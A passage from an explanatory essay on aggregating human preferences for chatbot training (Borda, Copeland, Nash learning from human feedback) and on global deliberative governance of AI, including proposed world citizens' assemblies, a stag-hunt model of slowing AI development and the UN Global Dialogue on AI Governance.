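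If W, C and N were three chatbot answers judged by the hundred voters, C would get the highest score, as it did under Borda. Many companies first replace each set of mixed judgments with the majority's choice, which turns the method into the *Copeland rule*. This rule counts the pairwise contests each answer wins. W, C and N would tie because each wins one.

The chatbot's original answer probabilities also affect the result. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β controls how strongly scores matter, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose a chatbot originally gives one answer 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent. Even if the multiplier for the second answer is four times as large, the chatbot will still give the first answer 69 per cent of the time.

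Real reward models can also score one answer above another that everyone prefers, which no standard voting rule would do. A model scores answers by their shared features, so it can't adjust one score without changing many others. The settings that best fit most comparisons may therefore get a unanimous one wrong.

A single comparison from each person also reveals too little about how strongly they feel. If voters split evenly between two answers, they might all be nearly indifferent, or they might be two groups with strong and opposite convictions. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these cases apart. The world body should therefore ask each voter more than one question.

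Newer methods, known as *Nash learning from human feedback*, skip the scores and look for a chatbot whose answers do at least as well as any rival's in head-to-head comparisons. In simple cases this gives the maximal lottery described earlier. Halpern and colleagues report guarantees for people whose values for answers lie between 0 and 1. Let η measure how reliably they choose the answer they value more. When η is large and each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 2/η of the best possible average value. Nash learning reaches this limit, while the usual method guarantees at most about 1/η. The guarantees get worse as people become more reliable, because mistakes are informative. People make more of them when they care less about the difference.

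### Advisory assemblies on AI

Several writers want the public worldwide to deliberate on AI. Landemore proposes starting with a consultation through the largest companies' chatbots, which could reach hundreds of millions of people within months. People would then discuss the draft with each other online. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global citizens' assembly that could confirm, change or replace the draft.

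One objection is that chatbots might distort what people tell them. Landemore cites a comparison by The Economist of 25 AI models with survey respondents in 88 countries, in which the models' apparent values were often more extreme than the average person's. She replies that people could correct the machines' draft during the slower stages. No court could enforce the resulting "constitution". She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has gained influence over decades even though governments often violate it. She also expects countries that refused to take part to lose access to joint research and computer chips, though other governments would have to impose those penalties.

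In September 2026, Landemore and Tang's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* called for a world citizens' assembly on how fast AI should advance. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just said the pace should slow, but each company and country feared its rivals would continue.

Landemore and Tang compare this to a *stag hunt*, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each country, racing ahead is worth 2 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. A country should then slow down if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. Neither has to be forced, but each needs good evidence of what the other will do. Landemore and Tang think this requires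 inspections and a witness that all sides trust. Inspectors who are hired by the companies and apply the companies' own safety limits can't reassure a rival government.

The argument fails if a country thinks that winning the race is worth more than a shared slowdown. In the example, if racing while the rival slowed down were worth 5, a country would do better to race whatever the rival did. The Trump administration seems to see it this way. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, quotes the president as saying "whoever wins AI, wins". Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead could ruin everyone, including the leader.

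The public may be easier to persuade. In five polls that Hendrix compares, between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. The polls used different wording and covered only one country, so they can't show what a world assembly would decide. But they suggest that many Americans could support an assembly's call to slow AI down even if their government opposed it.

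An assembly independent of governments can't command them, but governments could agree beforehand to follow it on some questions. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that assemblies could set limits on what officials may do in an emergency, when there is no time for public debate. An assembly could also review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. The world body could use an assembly the same way, for example to decide in advance what its enforcers may do if someone seizes a star system.

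### The United Nations dialogue on AI

The UN already has a forum in which every state can discuss AI, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva for two days in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), a panel of 40 independent experts presented a report, completed in three months, on AI's opportunities and risks. The two chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September.

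The dialogue can't bind anyone. Its central difficulty, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), is that including every country gives it legitimacy but makes agreement on anything substantial harder. Protecting children was a recurring theme, and few governments would oppose that in principle. They would find it much harder to agree on what AI or the distant future is ultimately for.

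The second session will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, when the new chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priority areas. Citizens' Track on AI, the campaign for public deliberation, has sent recommendations for giving citizens a part in it. The idea of a standing assembly also has some history. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) hoped that the assembly on food and climate described earlier, then being set up, could later take on AI.
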